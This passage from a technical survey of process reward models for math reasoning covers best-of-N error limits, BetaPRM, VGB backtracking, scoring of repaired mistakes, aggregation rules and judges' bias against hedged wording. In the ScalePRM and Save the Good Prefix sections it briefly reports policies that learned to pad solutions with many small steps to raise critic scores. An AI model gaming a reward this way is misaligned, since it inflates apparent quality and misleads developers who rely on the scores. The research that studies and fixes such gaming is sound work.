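ProcessBench shows the same tradeoff. On the MATH problems, PRISM found the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but cleared only 82.0% of the correct ones, down from 91.1%. F1 barely changed on MATH and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on the OlympiadBench problems. PRISM is an improvement only if missing an error is much worse than flagging a correct solution.

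### The limit on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues argue that it does, and derive a limit on best-of-N to show why. Suppose the policy writes *N* independent solutions to a problem, each correct with probability *p*. The critic approves or rejects each whole solution, approving a wrong one with probability *a* and rejecting a correct one with probability *b*. The developer then picks one of the approved solutions at random.

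A solution is correct and approved with probability *p*(1 − *b*), and wrong and approved with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. With a large *N*, the critic almost certainly approves at least one solution, so the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If the critic never rejects a correct solution, *b* is 0 and the limit becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*). With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. With *a* = 0.1, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. Sampling more solutions doesn't raise the limit, because every new batch adds correct and wrong approvals in the same proportion.

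If a critic produces no false positives, every solution it approves is correct, so false negatives only increase the number of solutions the developer has to generate. With *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, each solution has a 10% chance of being correct and approved. The developer then needs 44 solutions for a 99% chance of getting at least one that is correct and approved, compared with 21 if the critic makes no errors.

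This is the sense in which false negatives "only slow" the search, and the proof covers only the case *a* = 0. When the critic makes both kinds of error, false negatives lower the limit as well, as the general formula shows for *p* = 0.2:

| False-positive rate *a* | Limit if *b* = 0 | Limit if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With both rates at 0.5, selecting solutions with the critic is no better than picking at random. A critic can also do worse than random. On one problem from a Chinese olympiad, 3 of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions were right. When Feng and colleagues had the model judge all 64, it approved 55, of which 2 were right. A random pick from the approved solutions would be right 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for a random pick from all 64.

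The argument about false negatives also depends on the critic approving some of the correct solutions to each problem. If it rejects all of them, perhaps because they all use an unfamiliar method, sampling more solutions will not help. The policy must also generate its solutions independently of the critic. In a guided search, a false negative removes a prefix and every solution that would have continued from it, and a policy trained on the critic's scores may stop generating steps that the critic wrongly rejects.

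Real critics give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution instead of a random approved one. The result can be better than the limit if the highest scores are especially reliable, and worse if some rare kind of wrong solution gets those scores.

The benchmark figures can't directly replace *a* and *b*, because they are rates for steps and the formula needs rates for whole solutions. Suppose a critic approves a solution only if it approves every step, and its errors are independent. A wrong solution with three wrong steps would then pass at most 0.693³ = 33% of the time at the original critic's step rate. False negatives also accumulate, so a correct solution with ten steps would pass 64% of the time with the original critic and only 26% with PRISM.

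In their own tests, Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in best-of-N, with the largest best-of-N gains when the policy came from a different model family than the critic. In these tests, they added up the critic's scores for all solutions that reached the same answer, then took the answer with the largest total, which differs from the selection rule in the proof. One of the test sets was a sample of 100 MATH problems. When used as a training reward for a small policy, PRISM gave much better results than the original critic on grade-school problems but slightly worse results on olympiad problems.

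### Learning how far to trust a score

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues train BetaPRM, a critic that outputs a predicted success rate μ for each prefix and a concentration κ, which measures how far to trust the prediction. Together, μ and κ define a Beta distribution over the possible success rates, with standard deviation σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). With μ = 0.7, σ is about 0.20 if κ is 4 and about 0.06 if κ is 50.

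For each prefix, the training data includes the number *K* of *N* = 16 continuations that reached the right answer. A standard critic treats the fraction *K*/*N* as the correct score. BetaPRM instead learns to give the observed *K* a high probability. The table compares two predictions with the same success rate, μ = 0.75.

| Successes out of 16 | Probability if κ = 4 | Probability if κ is extremely high |
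|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.4% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.003% |

High confidence lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it sharply when it isn't. An extra penalty, proportional to |μ − *K*/*N*| · κ, discourages confidence in predictions that are far from the count. The penalty adjusts only κ, so it doesn't force μ to match a noisy count.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematical problems with pictures, such as diagrams and charts. The only public dataset they know of that reports the number of successful continuations for each prefix is multimodal. They built critics from four base models and had each one choose among 16 solutions. Each solution's score was its average μ over the steps minus a penalty for the share of steps with a high σ. Averaged over four test sets, accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard critic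 trained on the same data. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because they chose the size of the penalty and the cut-off for σ from a small grid, while the standard critic had nothing to tune.

The critics' ability to find errors hardly changed. On a benchmark of human step labels, overall F1 stayed the same for one base model, rose by up to 1.2 points for two, and fell by 0.6 points for the fourth. A critic can therefore get better at ranking solutions without getting better at finding mistakes.

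The reliability estimate also reduced computation. The policy started with four solutions instead of writing 16 at once. The program stopped if the top solution's pessimistic score was higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it took the strongest of the others, cut it at the first step with a poor score or at the most uncertain step, and had the policy continue from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than writing all 16, and accuracy rose slightly on every test set with both base models tested.

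To test whether the learned κ mattered, they ran the same procedure using a standard critic, with √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of σ. This substitute treats every score near 0.5 as uncertain and every score near 0 or 1 as certain. BetaPRM was more accurate on all four test sets and used fewer tokens in most cases.

These results are indirect evidence of calibration, which is how closely predicted success rates match observed ones. Li, Huang and colleagues don't report this for new problems. Their κ is also a prediction, so it could be too high on reasoning unlike the training data.

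### How small errors grow with length

A critic that is accurate at each step may still mislead a long search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple procedure that writes a solution one step at a time. It chooses each step with probability proportional to π · *V*, where π is the policy's probability for the step and *V* is the critic's estimate of the value after it. With an exact critic, this produces correct solutions in the same proportions as sampling from the policy and discarding every wrong solution.

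In their first example, the policy writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The critic is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the program writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, that adds about 2.4 a's, roughly half the standard deviation of 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, nearly five times the standard deviation of 50. The surplus grows in proportion to the length *H* but the standard deviation only to √*H*, so the ratio between them grows like ε√*H*. For long enough strings, the distribution the program samples from barely overlaps the intended one.

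None of these strings contains a c, so they are all correct, but the mix of solutions is damaged. This matters more when a developer wants varied solutions than when any correct one will do.

In the other example, the critic's error does affect quality. The policy writes zeros and ones at random, and the reward grows with the number of ones. With an exact critic, the program would write a one 73% of the time. If each score instead arrives one step late, it reflects every digit except the newest. The estimate is still never off by more than a factor of two, but it is the same for a zero and a one, so the program would pick each half the time, as it would with no critic.

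A critic of written reasoning could plausibly detect a mistake late. For example, it might detect the mistaken 49 pairs in the sum of odd numbers only when the next step compares the result with 50². The score would then come too late to prevent the mistake, but a program could still use it to decide whether to go back.

Even an exact critic can mislead a search that always takes the highest score. In another of their examples, the policy writes 20 binary digits at random. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, which has a probability of about 0.001, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward after a 1 is therefore twice that after a 0, so a greedy search takes the 1 and ends with 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the scores takes the 0 a third of the time, and the critic then guides it to the full reward. The greedy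 search fails because the scores are correct for a policy that writes the remaining digits at random, while the search uses the critic to choose them.

A low average error doesn't show that a critic is reliable either. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which half of the target solutions lie on a branch that the policy rarely enters. The critic's average squared error is tiny, but its scores on that branch give no information about which step to take next. They prove that no algorithm relying on such a critic can recover those solutions reliably unless it can also check finished solutions. A critic can therefore do well on a test set of typical prefixes and fail on the unusual ones that a search reaches.

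### Using the critic to step back

The proposed remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which lets the program delete its latest step. From any prefix, the program can move forward to a continuation, with weight π · *V*(continuation), or back to the previous prefix, with weight *V*(current prefix). It picks each move with probability proportional to its weight.

If the critic is exact, the forward weights add up to the value of the current prefix, so the program moves forward or back with equal probability. If the critic overrated the prefix, the forward weights add up to less than its score and the program is more likely to step back, so later scores can correct an earlier step. For example, if the prefix scores 0.6 and the forward weights add up to only 0.2, the program steps back with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If the prefix scores 0.2 and the forward weights add up to 0.6, the probability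 is 25%.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB comes as close as desired to the intended mix of solutions, provided that no score is off by more than a fixed factor and the program can check finished solutions exactly. Larger errors make VGB slower but don't change the final mix. Because VGB moves back and forth, the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, even with a perfect critic. If the scores are only accurate on average and there is no exact final check, they prove a weaker result, that VGB gives most good solutions at least a reasonable share of the probability.

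In tests, VGB stopped at the first complete solution it reached. On the three-letter task with a trained critic, it stayed closer to the intended mix of outputs than the forward-only procedure did, and its advantage grew with length. It also found correct answers in less time on a task designed so that the critic's feedback came late. When a small language model completed strings of nested brackets, VGB gave a good balance of accuracy and variety, and none of the block-by-block methods tested did better on both.

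The results on ordinary text and code were more modest. When a small model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the intended spread of lengths better, but the two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. When the model wrote sentences without the letter "e", a simple rule replaced the trained critic, and another language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

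As in proof search, the deleted steps are no longer in the text, so the critic scores the new continuation without them. VGB's benefits mostly required extra computation, and Rohatgi and colleagues didn't test it on mathematical problems written in prose.

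## Whether critics mark down useful detours

A language model that reasons at length tries out ideas, makes mistakes and changes course. If a critic lowers the score whenever this happens, a guided search will drop good solutions, and training a policy on the scores will discourage exploration. Yang and colleagues found that three widely used critics were less likely to accept a correct solution if it contained a mistake that the policy had repaired. The drop was large for two of them. It is less clear whether critics also mark down exploration that contains no mistake.

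### Four kinds of detour

Not every detour helps to find the answer, as the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99 can illustrate. In the invented solution, the policy first works out the small cases 1, 4 and 9. This exploration informs a later step, because the policy uses the pattern to detect that 4,900 is wrong. The count of 49 pairs is a mistake that the policy repairs. If the policy had counted 25 pairs correctly, written "wait" and counted them again, the recount would be needless doubt about a correct step.

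The remaining kind is a correct but useless digression. Suppose the policy calculates that the even numbers from 2 to 100 add up to 2,550 and never uses the result. It could have used that result to solve the problem, because each odd number from 1 to 99 is one less than the next even number, so subtracting 50 gives their sum, 2,500. A critic that scores the prefix ending in 2,550 receives the same text whether or not the policy later uses the result.

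A good critic can often tell a repair from needless doubt by checking whether the step being doubted was correct. Checking doesn't help it tell exploration from digression, because both are correct and the difference depends on what the policy writes next. A critic can at most estimate how often such a start proves useful, which is a judgement of value.

Someone who reads the finished solution can see what each step led to. *SeekJudge* (2026), which scores agents that operate a computer, uses human labels that mark a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step relies on its wrong result. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it. *ABSeeker* (2026) starts every step of a search agent at 1.0, so that reasonable exploration is not penalized, and then adjusts the score using clues worked out for the training question. One step in its example gets only 0.2 because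 the agent abandons its evidence for the right candidate and returns to a wrong one. A critic trained on labels like these would still have to predict them from only the steps taken so far.

### What the labels teach about recovery

PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first wrong step, so a critic trained on their labels has few examples of steps that follow a mistake and has to extrapolate when a policy corrects itself. If the labels instead mark every step after the first error as wrong, the critic learns that a solution can't recover from a mistake.

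Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the statements the policy hasn't retracted. They would represent the reasoning as a graph linking each statement to those it follows from, and the policy could add, change or delete statements as it reasoned.

Monte Carlo labels have the opposite fault. They often mark a mistaken step as correct because the policy can repair it later, as in the 49 pairs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes a filter for these cases. A language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step.

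In the odd-numbers example, the filter should label the four steps good, bad, good, good. A continuation from the end of Step 2 can reach 2,500 by this route only if it corrects the count, so Step 2 is labeled bad. By the end of Step 3, the prefix already contains the correction, so successful continuations still count. The critic can then learn that recovery is possible, but it no longer learns that the policy often repairs this mistake, which would help a search decide whether to drop the prefix.

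### How aggregation rules treat a repaired mistake

Even if a critic scores every step well, the rule that combines the scores may penalise the repair. A direct solution to the same problem might pair the numbers, count 25 pairs and give the answer, with values of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00 after those three steps. The values in the solution with the miscount were 0.75, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00. Both solutions start from 0.70.

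| Rule | Repaired solution | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.917 |
| Sum | 3.10 | 2.75 |
| Sum of changes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the minimum or the product, a solution can't recover from a low-scoring step, because no later step can raise either value. This does no harm here, because the rival solution is also right. But a wrong solution that the critic scores 0.60 at every step would beat the repaired one under the minimum, 0.60 to 0.40.

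If step scores are averaged, the repaired solution would need seven more steps with a score of 1.00 to overtake the direct one, so a policy could hide a mistake among trivial correct steps. Summing the scores is worse because it already ranks the longer solution higher. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding in training. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which raised the share of correct steps.

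Taking the last step's score removes the whole penalty for a detour only if the critic gives high scores to the steps that follow. A critic that had learned first-error labels perfectly would score the four steps 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the last score would be 0, the same as the minimum.

The sum of changes treats the two solutions alike because the scores in between cancel:

(*q*_1 − *q*_0) + (*q*_2 − *q*_1) + ... + (*q*_T − *q*_(T−1)) = *q*_T − *q*_0.

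Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Both solutions go from 0.70 to 1.00, so both total 0.30, however many steps they take.

This is an instance of *potential-based reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can add a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for every move from a state *s* to a state *s*′ without changing which policies are best. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the example. If Φ is the critic's score and the developer sets it to zero once the solution ends, the added rewards total −*q*_0 for every attempt at the problem, so they can't make one attempt better than another.

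Errors in the critic's scores for the middle steps cancel out in the total. If it scored the 49 pairs 0.05 instead of 0.40, Step 2 would lose 0.70 and Step 3 would gain 0.90, but the total would still be 0.30. An error in the final score doesn't cancel, which is a reason to take that score from the answer key.

This protection applies to the total for a complete solution. A training method that credits each step only with its own change in the critic's score would still discourage Step 2 by however much the score fell. A beam search compares unfinished prefixes, so it might drop the one scored 0.40 in favour of a rival scored 0.80 before the policy could recount. An algorithm that can step back, such as VGB, is less exposed to this problem.

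### Critics tested on repaired mistakes

Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all reach the right answer. In one set every step is correct, while in the other the policy makes a mistake and corrects it. They measured how often each critic judged the solutions correct.

| Critic | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
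| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues don't report how many solutions each set contains, what score counted as a verdict of "correct", or, most importantly, how they combined the step scores. If they used the minimum, a critic that rightly gave the mistaken step a low score would fail the whole solution, and the rule would have caused the drop. If they used the last score, as in their best-of-N tests, the drop means that the critics kept the score low after the policy had fixed the mistake. The solutions with repairs were probably also longer and harder, which could explain part of the difference.

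A second test scored individual steps. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 800 solutions to problems from MATH and AIME 2024, a difficult American competition. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled every step, including those after the first mistake. *Precision* is the share of a critic's approved steps that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct steps that it approves.

| Critic | Precision | Recall |
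|---|---|---|
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on *Math-Shepherd* data | 0.613 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on their own labels | 0.850 | 0.806 |

Skywork's critic and the published Math-Shepherd critic are too harsh, rejecting more than 60% of the correct steps. The first three critics in the table are too lenient. They approve nearly every correct step, but more than a third of the steps they approve are wrong.

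The two tests together suggest that the Qwen critic may have handled repaired mistakes best because it often failed to detect the mistakes. The two critics that lost the most in the first test are the harsh ones.

Two critics in the table were trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, but one approves 99% of the correct steps and the other approves 38%, so the labels alone don't determine how harsh or lenient a critic is. The cut-off, base model and training details must account for much of that gap. Moving the cut-off would make some harsh critics more lenient, but it wouldn't enable them to recognise a repair.

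### Labels that let an error end

Yang and colleagues trained the critic in the last row with two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on the mistake is also wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, sound approach.

In their example, the policy must rank five runners by speed. In Step 5 it computes 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625, which is actually 2.5 ÷ 4. Step 6 ranks the runners using that number, and Steps 7 and 8 check the work but repeat the error. Step 9 corrects the result to 1.6 and fixes the ranking, and Steps 10 and 11 confirm it. The new rules mark Steps 5 to 8 as wrong and Steps 9 to 11 as correct, whereas first-error labels would mark all seven as wrong.

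A language model that could see the right answer applied the rules. When people reviewed such annotations, they accepted 96.3% of o1's, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Models of that generation that didn't reason at length evidently had difficulty telling a repair from another error.

The critic trained on 1.7 million of these labels had an F1 of 0.83 on the step test, compared with at most 0.77 for the others. The people and the model that labelled the test followed the same rules used for this critic's training labels, which favours it, so the results on final answers are more convincing. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, the new critic picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, and the next best critic 77.8%. On AIME 2024, it tied with the published Math-Shepherd critic at 8 of 30 problems. When the critics instead chose among eight candidates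 at every step, the new one led 75.0% to 74.0% on MATH and five problems to four on AIME.

Some of that lead could come from having more data. Yang and colleagues trained another critic on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first mistake. With 64 solutions to choose from, its accuracy on MATH was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for a critic trained on the full solutions. When they gave it extra solutions so that both critics had the same number of labelled steps, the gap on MATH disappeared. On AIME, the critic trained on full solutions still solved seven problems to the other's five, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence. Labels after the first mistake are useful as additional data from the same solutions, but this experiment doesn't establish that they teach anything about recovery that other labels couldn't.

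The new critic's lead over the average of its rivals grew from 0.4 points on grade-school problems to 8.0 on AIME, while the average number of words such as "rethink" per solution rose from 2.5 to 12. This fits the idea that ordinary critics are less reliable when a solution reconsiders earlier steps, but the AIME problems are also much harder and their solutions are five times as long.

### Guided search on long reasoning

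If critics misjudge long, winding solutions, they should guide a policy poorly while it writes one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that beam search with a process reward model didn't consistently beat methods without one on long reasoning. They attribute this to the expected quality of steps, which either falls throughout the solution or rises to a peak and then falls.

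Their remedy is to stop the search at the peak. To detect when quality has stopped rising, the program measures how far each score is from nearby scores in standard deviations (a *z-score*). The method did better than both ordinary guided search and the methods without a critic, on several mathematics benchmarks and with models of several sizes.

The curve could fall because the critic marks down late corrections or because the policy writes worse steps as it goes on. The success of early stopping fits both explanations. Either way, the critic's early scores seem to be a better guide than its late ones.

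Stopping the reasoning itself early, rather than a search, can weaken the justification even when the answer is still correct. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shortened reasoning with full reasoning in such cases, and the shortened version justified its answer less well in 63 of 64 comparisons.

Critics can also misguide a search when the solutions are short. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) used beam search with ordinary instruction-following models. Guided by a critic trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43.2% of MATH problems with four candidates, but 23.0% with a hundred. A wider search gives the critic more chances to score a bad prefix too highly. Long detours can't explain this decline, so some of the critics' failures on long reasoning may have the same cause.

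Zhou and colleagues trained their own critic on how much a prefix helps. Several small models try the problem with and without the prefix, and the difference in their success rates is the prefix's *gain*. In principle, this method gives full credit to an incomplete or unusual prefix that contains a key idea. With the same Llama model, the critic's accuracy rose from 57.4% with four candidates to 73.6% with a hundred.

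For a single model, gain is *q*_t − *q*_0, the sum of the changes in value up to *t*. Since *q*_0 is the same for every prefix of a problem, gain and value rank those prefixes in the same order. The improvement over critics trained on value must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as averaging over several models and training on pairs of prefixes. Zhou and colleagues didn't test how their critic scores solutions with repaired mistakes.

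*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) is a critic built for long reasoning with branches and self-corrections. It scores each step for its logical quality, its fit with the neighbouring steps and its agreement with the final response. The agreement criterion could still lower the score of an abandoned branch, even if that branch gave the policy useful information. The critic also scores the whole solution separately, by extracting its general strategy and testing whether a policy can solve the problem by following it. This second score should penalise detours less, because it ignores the details of how the solution was reached.

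### Detours that are waste

Some detours deserve a low score. *ThoughtFold* (2026) cuts segments out of correct solutions, checks the result to find which ones the policy could have skipped, and trains the policy to bypass them. This is a reasonable test of whether the final argument needs a segment, but a weaker test of whether the segment helped the policy find that argument. For example, a proof that uses 25 pairs doesn't need the small cases 1, 4 and 9, but they exposed the miscount.

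*OPERA* (2026) gives a step credit for reflection if it contains a word that signals reflection and makes the reference answer more probable. Each additional credited step earns less, so the policy gains little from adding ever more corrections.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to separate good detours from bad ones. In its second stage of training, a language model judge reads the problem, the right answer and the complete solution. It labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an error or a *reversion*, where the policy needlessly doubts or abandons correct reasoning. Solutions with a wrong answer get no reward, so a policy can't gain from a short solution that is wrong.

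A correct solution with *N* steps gets the reward

*S* · (1 − 0.05*m*)(1 − 0.20*d*)(1 − 0.25*v*)(1 − 0.40*e*) / (1 + 0.5 ln(*N* + 1)),

where *S* is the share of useful steps and *m*, *d*, *v* and *e* are the shares of mechanical steps, redundant steps, reversions and errors. The table applies the formula to a correct solution with three useful steps, and then adds one step of each kind.

| Added step | Reward |
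|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Useful | 0.55 |
| Mechanical | 0.41 |
| Redundant | 0.39 |
| Reversion | 0.39 |
| Error | 0.37 |

Any step that isn't useful lowers the share *S* from 1 to 0.75, which reduces the score far more than the separate penalties do. Exploration therefore lowers the score very little if the judge labels it useful, and a lot if it doesn't. The training definition of an error includes invalid steps in solutions that end correctly, so a corrected mistake can lower the score slightly more than needless doubt. But the prompt for the separate model that evaluates the results exempts mistakes that the policy explicitly corrects.

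With one set of training problems, this stage reduced the average solution from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 65.9% to 66.4%. The policy had evidently been writing much that was unnecessary. Before this stage, though, it could solve 14 of the 15 problems in each half of AIME 2025 at least once in 128 attempts. Afterwards it solved 12 in one half and 13 in the other, while its result on AIME 2024 didn't change. These drops are small, but they would fit a policy that had lost some unusual ways of solving problems along with the unnecessary text.

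Needless doubt seems to be a minor part of that waste. Across five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, 0.6% to 2.1% of steps were reversions and 6.6% to 12.3% were redundant. These figures exclude solutions that hit the length limit, where doubt may be most common.

### Credit for a sound beginning

A developer can also avoid the problem by limiting the critic's role. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic only to find the first mistake in solutions that reach a wrong answer. Correct solutions get the full reward regardless of the critic's scores, so a mistake that is later repaired doesn't reduce it. In a failed solution, the steps before the first mistake get partial credit and those after it get none.

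Among 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and these opening steps made up 34% of the solution on average. To test whether the openings were worth keeping, Liu, Yu and colleagues took AIME 2025 problems that a policy had failed in all 32 attempts and had it write 32 continuations from the correct opening of each attempt. At least one continuation succeeded on 8 of the competition's 30 problems. But the policy got up to 1,024 more tries per problem, so some of the successes may be due more to the extra tries than to the openings.

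The critic was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the first step it scored below 0.8 counted as the first mistake. The policy soon exploited this by splitting its work into more, smaller steps, which put more text before the first mistake. The fix was to withhold credit from the last part of that text, a stretch as long as the problem statement.

This fix, which uses the critic only to locate errors in failed solutions, raised average accuracy over eight test sets by 1.4 to 1.9 points for each of three policies, compared with rewarding only the final answer. Mixing the same critic's average step score into the reward for every solution lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The fix still gives no credit for recovery in a failed solution. If the policy repaired the 49 pairs and then made an error in the last line, only Step 1 could receive credit.

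Scoring the beginning of a long solution can also save computation. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models write 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem. The Qwen critic scored the openings, and the models continued only the best 16. A majority vote over those 16 solutions was about as accurate as one over 64 full solutions (−0.1 to +1.1 points) and used less than 30% of the tokens. A vote among 16 solutions is often nearly as good as one among 64, so the critic accounts for only part of this result. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they contain too little for the critic to judge.

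Such pruning is risky if policies often recover from a bad start, but Liao and colleagues argue that they don't. They made a 7-billion-parameter model answer immediately after its first step, which they defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was correct 40% less often. But a wrong early answer doesn't mean that the first step contained a mistake, because the policy may still have been exploring.

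Their other experiment measures recovery more directly. They collected 53 problems, each with a flawed first step from which two models had failed to recover, and had eight reasoning models continue from that step. Most scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started afresh. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did no worse, so a critic that dropped these openings would have saved it some tokens without making it more accurate.

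## Whether critics reward premature confidence

A policy shows premature confidence when it asserts a conclusion before the steps so far support it. Suppose a policy is asked to sum the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and writes only two steps. It first states that the numbers clearly form 49 pairs that each sum to 100, then gives the answer 4,900. An overgenerous critic scores these steps 0.85 and 0.90.

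Under the minimum rule, this short wrong solution scores 0.85 and ranks above both the direct correct solution (0.80) and the correct solution with the repaired miscount (0.40). Under the last-score rule, it scores 0.90 and ranks below both, which score 1.00. The product ranks it barely above the direct solution, 0.765 to 0.76, and the mean ranks it between the two correct solutions.

The ranking doesn't show why the critic's score was too high. The critic may have responded to the word "clearly" or to the quick answer, or it may have failed to detect the miscount.

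### Three claims in one objection

The charge that critics reward premature confidence combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that critics reward *assertive wording*, giving a step a higher score because it sounds certain. A researcher can test this by changing the wording and leaving the content alone. Another is that critics reward *early answers*, giving a solution a higher score because it reaches an answer in few steps. To test this, the researcher has to vary when the answer comes and keep its correctness fixed. The third is that critics give *unsupported scores*, which are high scores that a prefix doesn't warrant, whatever its tone or length. To test this, the researcher has to compare the scores with the correctness of the steps, or with how often continuations succeed.

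Rewarding premature confidence is different from rewarding a short, correct solution. "There are 25 pairs that each sum to 100, so the answer is 2,500" deserves a high score. It is also a useful control because it matches the wrong solution in length and tone. If a critic scores both 0.90, it has missed the miscount, and neither length nor tone explains why that score is right for one solution and wrong for the other.

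*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a *judgment error*, where the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to see a mistake, from a *judgment bias*, where something irrelevant to the task shifts the verdict. In its example of assertiveness bias, a judge prefers "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" to a plain statement that 0.9 is greater.

### Assertive and hedged wording

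In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how wording affects step-level critics. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and measured how much the scores of two 7-billion-parameter critics changed. Four kinds of rewrite kept the reasoning intact, and the other four damaged it or its link to the question.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-PRM |
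|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The top four rows are evidence against the idea that these critics mainly respond to style. But the rewrites never varied how certain the text sounded. A typical one changed "compute the sum of the first three terms" to "add the initial three numbers together". The data check may also have made the critics look a little better than they are, because people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5, so faulty pairs with smaller score changes could stay in the data.

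In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted empty confidence markers, such as "clearly" and "by definition", into reasoning steps and scored the results with five critics. In a sample that human annotators checked, the markers left the answer unchanged in 99.8% of cases and the reasoning valid in 98.9%. Shihab and colleagues report that the markers distorted the critics' calibration. That distortion could raise or lower scores, so the result doesn't show that "clearly" reliably raises them. They name a main weakness for four of the critics, and in each case it is sensitivity to reordered steps or padding.

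Neither experiment compared a hedged step with an assertive version of the same step. Researchers have made that comparison with language models acting as judges and with reward models that score whole answers. In those studies, the larger effect was a penalty for hedging.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers and asked models to grade them against a reference answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured a reward model's average scores for plain, assertive and hedged statements.

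| Measure | Plain | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct answers accepted | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B: correct answers accepted | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Human judges: accuracy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Reward model: average score | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |

In every row for an automated judge, plain answers score highest and hedged answers score lowest. Adding "I am confident that" doesn't raise an answer's score, but adding "I'm not sure, but" lowers it a lot, even when the judge is given the correct answer. The human judges hardly reacted to either phrase.

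Newer reward models also penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models favoured the direct one, although the hedged one is more honest. Removing a single direction from each model's internal representation greatly reduced the penalty, which suggests that the models had learned a simple association with hedging phrases.

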